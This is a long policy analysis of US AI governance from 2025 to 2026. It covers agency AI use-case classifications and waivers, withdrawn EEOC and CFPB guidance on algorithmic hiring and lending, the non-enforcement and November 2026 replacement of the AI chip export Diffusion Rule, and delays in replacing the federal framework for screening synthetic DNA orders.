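Agencies reclassified uses much more often than they waived safeguards. The inventory lists 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that agencies determined were not, about one for every four they did class as high-impact. The Energy Department removed the label from two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records system. FedScoop describes only one waiver in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos. The Energy Department waived the independent review for that tool, which it did not consider high-impact.

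Some of these decisions are easy to defend, since a general office assistant seldom decides anything about a person. Others have no public explanation. Customs and Border Protection, for example, downgraded a mobile identity check for travellers and deleted the safeguard details it had previously published. Much depends on how agencies interpret the phrase "principal basis". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to judge whether AI plays any part in a decision. The old memo used the same phrase, so the ambiguity predates Trump's memo, but a less senior official can now resolve it.

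*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent analysis of the published data, found that roughly seven in ten agencies had entered nothing for each of the main safeguards. This figure overstates the failure because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires those entries only for high-impact uses in full deployment, and several agencies reported no such uses. A blank field also does not prove that an agency skipped the safeguard.

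Audits are the best check on agencies' own classifications, but there have been few. In May 2026 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Small Business Administration (SBA) had not consistently reported its AI uses. The SBA had identified no high-impact uses by April. In September the SBA's inspector general asked for better classification of such uses and an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

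Exceptions may become more common. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the department's October 2026 policy lets its chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including bans on particular uses. OMB's M-25-21 still applies to the department, so waiving one of OMB's minimum practices should require a written risk assessment for the specific system.

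### Hiring by the government

M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for a federal hiring decision, including pre-employment screening. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that this presumption seldom applies. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the OPM memo covers AI that drafts job announcements, evaluates applicants or checks files before an offer. The office argues that if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the AI's result, the official's own judgement justifies the decision, so the AI is not its principal basis.

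Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected to the treatment of applicant evaluations. An AI summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job, and under this reading the agency need not test the tool first. The office's argument also depends on officials having time for an independent review. In October an Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If reviewers simply approve whatever the software proposes, the tool would again count as high-impact under the office's own test.

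### Hiring and lending by private companies

OMB's memos do not bind private employers. The EEOC had advised those employers in two technical assistance documents, a form of guidance, but removed both from its website in late January 2025. The first, from May 2022, explained how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to hiring software. The second, from May 2023, covered Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

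The 2023 document covered disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral screens out one group more than another and the employer cannot show that the job requires it. A common first check is the four-fifths rule, which compares the groups' selection rates. If software passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 67%, and the rule treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. The EEOC explained that a tool could pass this check and still be unlawful, and that an employer could be responsible for a tool that a vendor had designed.

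Both statutes remained in force after January 2025, and Title VII has expressly covered disparate impact since 1991. But employers lost the EEOC's explanation of how it would judge their software, including its guidance on vendors, which they could have used when negotiating contracts.

Lenders' main duty, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and the CFPB's Regulation B, is to give applicants who are refused credit the specific reasons, or tell them that they can ask for them. In circulars of 2022 and 2023, the CFPB explained that this also applies to decisions made by complex algorithms, and that a lender may not tick a reason on a standard form if it was not the real one. The duty itself does not depend on the circulars.

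In a notice of 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including interpretive rules, policy statements and advisory opinions, with immediate effect. One was an October 2024 circular on background reports and algorithmic scores that employers buy from outside companies. It explained that the Fair Credit Reporting Act may require employers to get the worker's permission and, before a dismissal or refusal, to provide a copy of the report. The Act still applies. The CFPB left open the possibility of restoring some of the documents, so companies could not tell which of its interpretations it had abandoned permanently.

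### Enforcement after the guidance

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, is the best evidence for the view that withdrawing AI guidance changes nothing important if the statutes stay the same. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 employers that used its screening tools had rejected him. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

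In May 2025, four months after the EEOC removed its guidance, Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action open to other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its tools had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period at issue. The case shows that the statutes can apply to AI hiring tools without the guidance, and to vendors as well as employers.

The Mobley case is weaker evidence that private lawsuits can replace a federal agency. Mobley sued while the guidance was still online, and in April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting his right to proceed. Few applicants know which software rejected them, let alone how it treated other people, and an individual cannot demand an employer's records before suing. The EEOC can obtain those records when it investigates a complaint.

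Federal agencies then cut back enforcement of disparate impact for reasons that had little to do with the guidance. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority under every statute. That September the EEOC instructed staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact, leaving those workers to sue on their own. In November the CFPB proposed amending Regulation B to say that the credit statute does not cover disparate impact. Lenders have a separate duty to explain refusals, but explanations to individual applicants will seldom reveal a pattern across thousands.

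States have filled part of the gap. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million over claims that its automated underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that it sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusals. California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025, and an Illinois law against discriminatory AI in employment took effect in January 2026. Colorado also passed a law on automated decisions. Federal statutes still protect applicants in states without such rules, but these applicants may have to find the evidence and pay for the lawsuit without a regulator's help.

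## AI chip exports: a rule left on the books but not enforced

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it, but the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until 19 November 2026.

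The enforcement gap was wider than Commerce had announced. The Diffusion Rule had incorporated an older licence requirement for chips sold to Chinese-owned companies outside China, and for more than a year exporters could not tell whether Commerce had stopped enforcing that requirement too.

### What the rule would have required

BIS controls exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses, under a permanent statute passed in 2018. An exporter needs a licence to ship a controlled item unless an exception applies. The controls still apply after export, so they also cover resale from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. Since October 2022 BIS has used these powers to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can obtain, with some reversals, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

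The Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement worldwide and sorted countries into groups. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) lists 18 exempt allies, including Canada, Japan, France and the United Kingdom. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries could not buy the chips. The rule capped purchases by about 120 other countries.

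The caps were set in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800. A capped country could generally receive 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A separate low-volume exception, described in Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), let a small buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s. Larger operators could apply for approval as trusted data centres.

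The rule also contained the first US export control on model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the control applied only to privately held weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's reporting order. A developer would have needed permission to copy such weights to data centres in many countries, even ones it ran itself.

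### Objections from industry and allies

Nvidia, which makes most of the affected chips, argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Foreign customers who could not get enough American chips would have a reason to buy from other suppliers, including Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei that wanted their business. Companies also faced the cost of applying for licences for buyers with no connection to China.

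The allies objected to how the rule ranked them. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 exempt countries, so a data centre in Germany could have bought chips without a cap while one in Poland could not, although both countries belong to the same single market. Trump's Commerce Department adopted this argument, warning that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon, a research firm that tracks sanctions and export controls. Commerce also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

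Jenner & Block say the rule was meant to limit what adversaries could use to build advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. A chip sold legally to a third country can be smuggled to China or used where it is on behalf of a Chinese customer. If officials require licences only for exports to countries they already distrust, smugglers can move to another country. A worldwide requirement avoids this problem, but most of the licences concern honest buyers. Which approach is better depends largely on how much diversion there is and how quickly BIS can spot a new route, and neither was publicly known in 2025.

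### A press release in place of a repeal

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, Commerce committed on 13 May 2025 to publishing a notice rescinding the rule, telling its enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime, and issuing a replacement "in the future". It set no date for the notice or the replacement. The announcement was also unclear about the rule's status. The web page said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF, dated a day earlier, said that it had "initiated" one.

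BIS published three guidance documents the same day. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, advice to industry on preventing diversion, and a warning about using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series. In these documents, BIS explained how it read the law it was still enforcing, but it did not restore any part of the Diffusion Rule.

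BIS could have published a short rescission in the Federal Register within days. The 2018 statute lets it change export rules without first taking public comments, and it has used that power for other export rules since. A formal rescission would also have required BIS to decide in May 2025 which of the older provisions came back, because an agency repealing a regulation must write out the text that will stand afterwards. BIS instead issued a press release, which required no such drafting, and left the question open.

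### The older requirement inside the rule

In November 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applied wherever the buyer itself was located, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by setting up a subsidiary in Malaysia.

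BIS put this requirement in section 744.23 of the export regulations, which covers particular end users. It applied to two classes of chip, called ".a" and ".b" after their places in the control list, and the .a chips are the more powerful. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for .a chips into section 742.6, as part of the new worldwide licence requirement. As long as BIS enforced the worldwide requirement, the move changed little for Chinese-owned buyers, who needed a licence either way.

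In autumn 2025, on a literal reading of the rules, an exporter could have shipped 1,000 of the most powerful chips (.a) to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence. Section 744.23 no longer covered .a chips, and section 742.6 covered them only through the worldwide requirement, which Commerce had said it would not enforce. If the subsidiary had ordered the weaker .b chips, section 744.23 would still have required a licence. No official had intended to control the weaker chips more strictly, so a careful exporter would have suspected that the older requirement for .a chips survived, but would not have found that written anywhere.

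On Sunday 31 May 2026, BIS published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a rare weekend release, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight noted. In response to exporters' questions, BIS confirmed that it still enforced the 2023 requirement for .a chips. It reasoned that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the non-enforcement policy did not cover it. BIS was therefore enforcing a single paragraph of section 742.6 for sales to Chinese-owned companies but not for sales to anyone else.

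Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the ambiguity to how Commerce rolled back the Diffusion Rule. BIS issued guidance resolving it 383 days after the press release. In BIS's view the law had never changed, so anyone who had shipped without a required licence in the meantime had broken it. The guidance reminds exporters how to report their own violations.

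BIS was more lenient with the recipients. "Until further notice", its guidance did not require genuine data centre operators who otherwise complied with the regulations to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips. This avoided shutting down working data centres over a question that BIS had taken a year to answer. It also let Chinese-owned operators keep the computing power they had acquired while the rule was unclear.

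### Was the press release itself a rule?

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether Commerce had been required to submit its announcement to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which covers some policy documents as well as regulations.

Commerce replied in January 2026 that it had only begun a process and had not rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until a rulemaking was complete. It relied on a test that a federal appeals court applied in a 2018 case, *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, under which an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. On enforcement, Commerce argued that it had merely told the public how it meant to use its discretion.

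GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (12 May 2026) treats the two halves of the announcement separately. GAO agreed with Commerce about the rescission, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule and there was nothing yet for Congress to review.

GAO disagreed about enforcement. It treated Commerce's order to staff not to enforce the rule as a finished decision because Commerce had not published a draft, invited comments or left any later step at which the order might change. GAO rejected the *Soundboard* test as irrelevant because that case concerned when a private party can sue an agency, while the Congressional Review Act concerns what Congress may oversee.

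The remaining issue was whether the policy fell under an exception for rules about an agency's own procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. Commerce compared its policy to earlier government decisions on enforcement that GAO had placed within this exception, such as the Justice Department's 2018 "zero-tolerance" memo on prosecuting people who crossed the border illegally. GAO answered that the memo had changed how prosecutors used their time without changing immigration law, whereas Commerce had set aside a whole regulation, so its licensing and reporting duties no longer operated. GAO also cited Commerce's prediction that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties" as evidence that the policy was not purely an internal procedure.

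GAO's distinction is not always easy to apply. GAO had earlier exempted an Education Department policy that for twelve months spared student borrowers the usual penalties for missed payments. The borrowers' debts remained law, as did the exporters' duties. But interest on the debts kept accruing and the penalties were due to return on a known date, while Commerce had no plan to ever enforce the Diffusion Rule.

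The decision had little immediate effect. GAO cannot order an agency to enforce a regulation, and 19 days later BIS was still relying on its non-enforcement policy in the May guidance. Even if Commerce had submitted the policy to Congress, Trump could have vetoed a resolution cancelling it. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that companies had to judge the risk for themselves. The usual time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, so the next administration could pursue an exporter who had ignored the Diffusion Rule. The exporter would have a strong defence, however, because the government had publicly promised not to enforce the rule.

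### A draft replacement that BIS withdrew

BIS had come close to replacing the rule before GAO's decision. On 26 February 2026 it sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for review. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) links it to an entry in the government's 2025 regulatory agenda, in which BIS planned to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and create a more streamlined system for sending American AI technology abroad. This plan was narrower than the complete break the press release had suggested.

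In early March Reuters reported on a draft that kept a global approach. According to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026), which summarises the Reuters report, foreign governments might have had to invest in American AI data centres or give security assurances before their countries could receive 200,000 chips or more. The timing suggests that this was the rule under review, or a version of it. Biden's officials had based the number of chips a country could buy on its reliability, whereas the new draft would have let a government improve its position partly by spending money in the United States.

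BIS withdrew the rule after about two weeks, on 13 March according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). That was 304 days after the press release and 251 days before a replacement took effect.

### What the November 2026 rule changed

BIS published the replacement on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, effective the same day, with comments due by 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order changed the government's term.

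The rule removes the worldwide licence requirement and most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions, and restores the earlier list of countries to which exports need a licence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the removal as formalising the rescission announced in May 2025 and notes that BIS had never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

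Two parts of the Diffusion Rule survive. One is an exception that lets companies export chips for certain manufacturing work without a licence. The other is the worldwide reach of a rule that applies US controls to chips made abroad with American technology, which matters a good deal because factories outside the United States make most advanced AI chips.

BIS's November rule deletes the control on model weights, category 4E091, without replacing it. No company had ever needed a licence under that control, so nothing changed in practice, but until then BIS had left open whether it would enforce or revise it. Developers of the most advanced models may now store copies of the weights in most countries without asking BIS, although sanctions and embargoes still apply. Developers have commercial reasons to guard the weights, so losing the control probably matters most where they rent space in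 foreign data centres that are less secure than their own.

#### Remote access

The most important addition covers computing power that Chinese companies rent. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to a company from China, Macau or another embargoed country. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS will decide applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts to users, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

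The threshold is 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, even running constantly at its theoretical maximum with 16-bit numbers. The rule therefore reaches customers far smaller than the leading AI developers. Morrison Foerster point out that the computing power of linked data centres counts together if they share work as a single system. A Chinese customer might still stay under the threshold by renting from several unconnected centres. That would be awkward for training a large model but less so for running an existing one.

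If a data centre bought its chips to serve other customers and later begins to serve a Chinese company above the threshold, whoever holds the chips must also obtain a licence. Centres that were already doing so before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one if they want to continue, or they may "face future export restrictions".

#### Five more countries

BIS also now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. None of the five was among the 18 allies exempt under Biden's rule, so exports to them would have needed a licence or space under a cap from May 2025.

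This is a compromise between the two sides of the original dispute. Most of the 120 countries that Biden's rule capped face no new restriction, which addresses much of the complaint from allies and industry. But the Trump administration has accepted that friendly countries sometimes need a licence requirement. Because the list is short, dealers who want to divert chips can still move to a sixth country until the Secretary adds it.

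#### The status of earlier deployments

Morrison Foerster also says the rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access. BIS's own past advice complicates those assertions. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley concludes that data centres could lawfully rent such power to Chinese customers until the new rule.

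The dispute affects what BIS can penalise. If remote access was lawful before 19 November 2026, BIS can only ask operators to apply for licences from now on. If some deployments already needed a licence, for instance because the operator was Chinese-owned and had bought the chips without one, BIS could punish the original sale. The 2009 and 2014 opinions would not protect the seller, because they were about renting out computing power, not shipping chips.

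### How long the gap lasted

The gap between the press release of 13 May 2025 and the replacement of 19 November 2026 is 555 days, or 553 if measured from the date when companies would have had to comply. Neither figure fits every part of the rule, because some parts have no replacement and one never stopped being law.

| Subject | Before 13 May 2025 | During the gap | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
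| Chips for Chinese-owned companies outside China | Licence required since November 2023 | Licence required, but BIS did not confirm this for the most powerful chips until 31 May 2026 | Licence required |
| Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence or cap due to apply from 15 May 2025 | Not enforced | Licence required, except for American companies |
| Chips for the other capped countries | Licence or cap due to apply from 15 May 2025 | Not enforced | Earlier country list restored; no worldwide requirement |
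| Weights of closed models above 10²⁶ operations | Licence due to apply from 15 May 2025 | Not enforced | No control |
| Remote access by Chinese companies | Not restricted as an export | Not restricted as an export | Licence required above 12 million TPP |

Commerce abandoned the Diffusion Rule before compliance began, so dropping it did not change what exporters were doing. By contrast, exporters had already been applying for licences under the 2023 requirement, which was in doubt for 383 days, and Commerce's announcement gave them a reason to stop.

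### Did more chips reach Chinese companies?

In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and adds that some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information reports that Nvidia sold more than $7 billion in chips to China through the same business connection. These are the largest publicly reported sales relevant to the question. Both figures concern a relationship that lasted for years, so an unknown part of the money may have been paid before May 2025.

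Whether the gap made these sales easier depends on who owned Megaspeed. Johnson calls it a Chinese company. If its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, the 2023 requirement covered every advanced chip it bought, so unlicensed sales to it were illegal with or without the Diffusion Rule. Otherwise, it could buy chips for a data centre in a country such as Singapore or Malaysia without a licence until November 2026.

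The Diffusion Rule would have made a difference in that case. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $12 billion buys about 400,000 chips, eight times the three-year cap for a typical country. Megaspeed would have needed approval as a trusted operator, and officials would have had to examine its ownership and customers first. They might still have approved it, or the chips might have reached China by another route.

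Rented computing power is harder still to attribute to the gap. BIS clearly believed that foreign data centres were already selling significant amounts of it to Chinese companies, because it gave them a deadline for obtaining licences. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the November rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). If he is right, the practice began before the Diffusion Rule existed. That rule did not ban it, but its caps would have limited the number of chips available to rent in places like Malaysia. The gap therefore probably allowed more remote access, but nobody can work out how much more.

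The confusion over the 2023 requirement could have had the most direct effect. Exporters asked BIS whether it still applied, and BIS felt the need to reassure data centres that they could keep their chips. This suggests that some companies had shipped or received chips without a licence, but it doesn't prove it, since a cautious lawyer would also ask whether the requirement applied before advising a client to hold back an order. Voluntary disclosures to BIS might eventually show how often this happened, if the agency publishes them.

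Two other policies changed Chinese access to chips in the same months and would have done so even if Commerce had kept the Diffusion Rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications to sell chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China, with volume limited to 50% of sales to American customers. Chips that reach China under these licences are lawful exports, so they should be counted separately from chips diverted through third countries.

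The other policy, which BIS introduced in September 2025, extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. BIS suspended the extension that November, and in November 2026 it prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A sale to such a subsidiary may therefore have been lawful for reasons unrelated to the Diffusion Rule, although the 2023 requirement would still have covered advanced chips if the subsidiary's ultimate parent was in China.

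## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers can order DNA by sending its sequence to a company that makes the molecule. Most orders are for ordinary research, but a few sequences come from dangerous viruses, bacteria or toxins. Many suppliers therefore screen orders by comparing each sequence with known dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. In April 2025 the US government made screening a condition of federal research grants. Nine days later Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework behind the condition, but they took 549 days.

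### Why an order on AI covered DNA

Screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) began as a voluntary practice. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government first issued guidance in 2010, and suppliers turned it into industry standards, which they updated in 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised the government's guidance on 13 October 2023 in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), which was also voluntary.

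On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework and told agencies that fund research to apply it through their grants. AI models may give people biological knowledge or designs that they could not have produced themselves, but a design can't hurt anyone until someone makes the physical molecule. Suppliers can screen orders for that molecule regardless of what software the customer used. OSTP (2024) presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI while keeping its benefits for biology.

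### How the 2024 framework worked

OSTP released the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 29 April 2024. As a condition of their life science grants, agencies would require grantees to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. The condition also covered benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. The framework put no legal duty on the suppliers themselves.

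A supplier qualified by attesting to its own compliance. OSTP's September 2024 revisions required someone with authority in the company to sign the statement and renew it by 1 January each year. The company also had to promise to tell its customers if it stopped complying.

In return for access to these customers, the supplier agreed to screen sequences and customers, report suspicious orders, keep records and protect its data. It had to establish every customer's identity, but it had to verify that the customer had a legitimate use only if the order contained a "sequence of concern", meaning one linked to a dangerous organism or toxin. OSTP let suppliers skip the legitimate-use check for sequences that met this definition but posed no known risk.

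The framework's standards were due to tighten. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), suppliers at first had to check orders in stretches of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. From 13 October 2026, the length would fall to 50. Suppliers would also try to screen for harmful sequences from organisms that the government did not already regulate, and manufacturers would build screening into benchtop DNA synthesizers. Before that date, a group of agencies chosen by OSTP was to review the science on which sequences were dangerous.

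Funding agencies had until 26 October 2024, 180 days after the framework's release, to impose the purchase condition. OSTP then gave researchers a grace period until April 2025. Agencies started at different times. The Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), a letter dated 22 November, gave the department's grant officers 30 days to add the condition to new awards. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025) gives 26 April 2025 as the start date for agencies funding life science research, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense.

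Trump revoked Biden's AI order 96 days before the purchase condition began. The condition still took effect because it was by then based on OSTP's framework and the agencies' own grant terms.

### Executive Order 14292 and its deadlines

On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, published as the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). Most of it concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. The order gave OSTP three tasks that bear on the DNA framework or on the research it was meant to make safer:

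| Task | Time allowed | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| Revise or replace the DNA screening framework | 90 days | 3 August 2025 |
| Revise or replace the 2024 policy on risky pathogen research | 120 days | 2 September 2025 |
| Produce a strategy for research without federal funding, including DNA screening | 180 days | 1 November 2025 |

OSTP missed the first two dates by a wide margin. On 24 June 2026, 325 days after the DNA framework was due, Senator Jon Ossoff (D-Georgia) wrote to OSTP's director that it was "unclear if a revised or new framework has been developed" and asked for a written answer by 17 July (Ossoff, 2026).

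The pathogen policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. It ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States and for certain research abroad, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Purely computational work stays eligible for funding unless it involves an "entity of concern". Some scientists who wanted tighter rules worried that the policy's vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government would support, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

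The White House issued the new DNA policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, 459 days late. OSTP had taken about six times as long as the order allowed, and most of the policy's requirements had not yet taken effect.

The delay in the new pathogen policy prolonged a restriction on research, because Trump had told OSTP to arrange the suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research at least until that policy was ready. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, stopped accepting applications for such work within two days of the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Trump gave no interim instruction for orders for synthetic DNA, so the delay there prolonged the uncertainty about whether the old restriction still applied.

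### Was the 2024 framework still in force?

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* says Trump's order "countermanded" the screening requirements. HHS took a different view. Its preparedness office, ASPR, carried a notice on its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that agencies "will revise or replace" the framework. The notice included no interim instructions for universities.

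The order's text supports arguments both for and against the 2024 framework remaining in force. The order contains no clause withdrawing the framework, and Trump's instruction to OSTP to revise it implies that it still existed. But he told agencies to make sure that grantees bought from suppliers following "the updated Framework", which OSTP had not written. Biden's instruction to apply the original version had ended when his AI order was revoked. From May 2025, therefore, no presidential instruction required agencies to impose the 2024 condition or prevented them from doing so.

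The case that the screening condition survived looks stronger, at least for grants that already contained it. A grant is an agreement between an agency and a recipient, and a new executive order does not by itself delete a term from it. The Energy Department had also told its staff that its letter would stay in effect "until superseded or canceled". A similar sentence in Trump's order could have provided the same continuity for all departments.

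Suppose three laboratories at a university were buying DNA in early 2026. The first had an Energy Department grant, so it had to buy from an attesting supplier and require the same of any partner receiving part of the grant. The second had another federal grant that did not mention screening, so it had to do so only if the framework applied without a written term, which is doubtful on either reading. The third had money from a private foundation and had never been covered.

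| | If the framework survived | If the order ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant containing the condition | Condition applies | Condition probably applies until the agency removes it |
| New federal grants | Agencies should still add the condition | Agencies may add it but need not |
| Privately funded purchases | No federal condition | No federal condition |
| Stricter standards due on 13 October 2026 | Due 23 days before the new policy | Never due |
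| Gap before the new policy | None | 549 days |

A university lawyer had good reason to assume that the condition still applied. Complying usually took little effort, since a buyer could look for the attestation on the supplier's website, and wrongly assuming that the condition had lapsed could put a grant at risk. Some universities had also adopted their own rules. Texas A&M's *Guidance on Purchasing of Synthetic Nucleic Acids or Synthesis Equipment* (2025) required attesting suppliers for all life science research from 26 April 2025, whatever the source of funding. California had a separate state law, AB 1963, on purchases by public universities. The University of California's *Guidance on Purchasing Gene Synthesis Equipment or Products* lists suppliers and their status under that law.

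Smaller institutions probably had a harder time. Even the start date varied between official notices. Rutgers, a New Jersey university, told its researchers that the framework took effect on 29 April 2025, three days later than the date Texas A&M used, and quoted Trump's 90-day instruction in the same notice. Researchers there could see that the rule was new and would be replaced, but they had no date for the replacement.

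### What suppliers did in the meantime

Many suppliers had screened orders before any grant required it, and they had commercial reasons to continue. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron says in *Sequence Screening* that it belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a shared protocol for checking sequences and customers. The company promises to update its attestation if it stops complying. It also says the consortium's guidelines are designed to comply with Biden's revoked AI order. A related company, Eurofins Genomics, told customers in *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* to expect stricter screening of short pieces of DNA from October 2026.

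These statements show what two suppliers promised, but a buyer could not tell from them how well either company screened. The government, which had relied on the companies' signatures, could not tell either. There was also hardly any earlier practice for comparison, because at most agencies the purchase condition had applied for only nine days before Trump's order.

The screening software improved during the gap. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) found that two of four recently updated programs reliably detected dangerous sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, exceeding the 2024 framework's standard. Upgraded versions of the other two also did better than before. Part of the industry could therefore meet the October 2026 standard months early. Horvitz, who works at Microsoft, still considered new screening methods urgently needed as AI design tools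 advance.

Screening software can catch dangerous orders only if suppliers use it. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. These targets don't measure current performance, but they suggest that Sentinel Bio thinks the industry hasn't met them yet.

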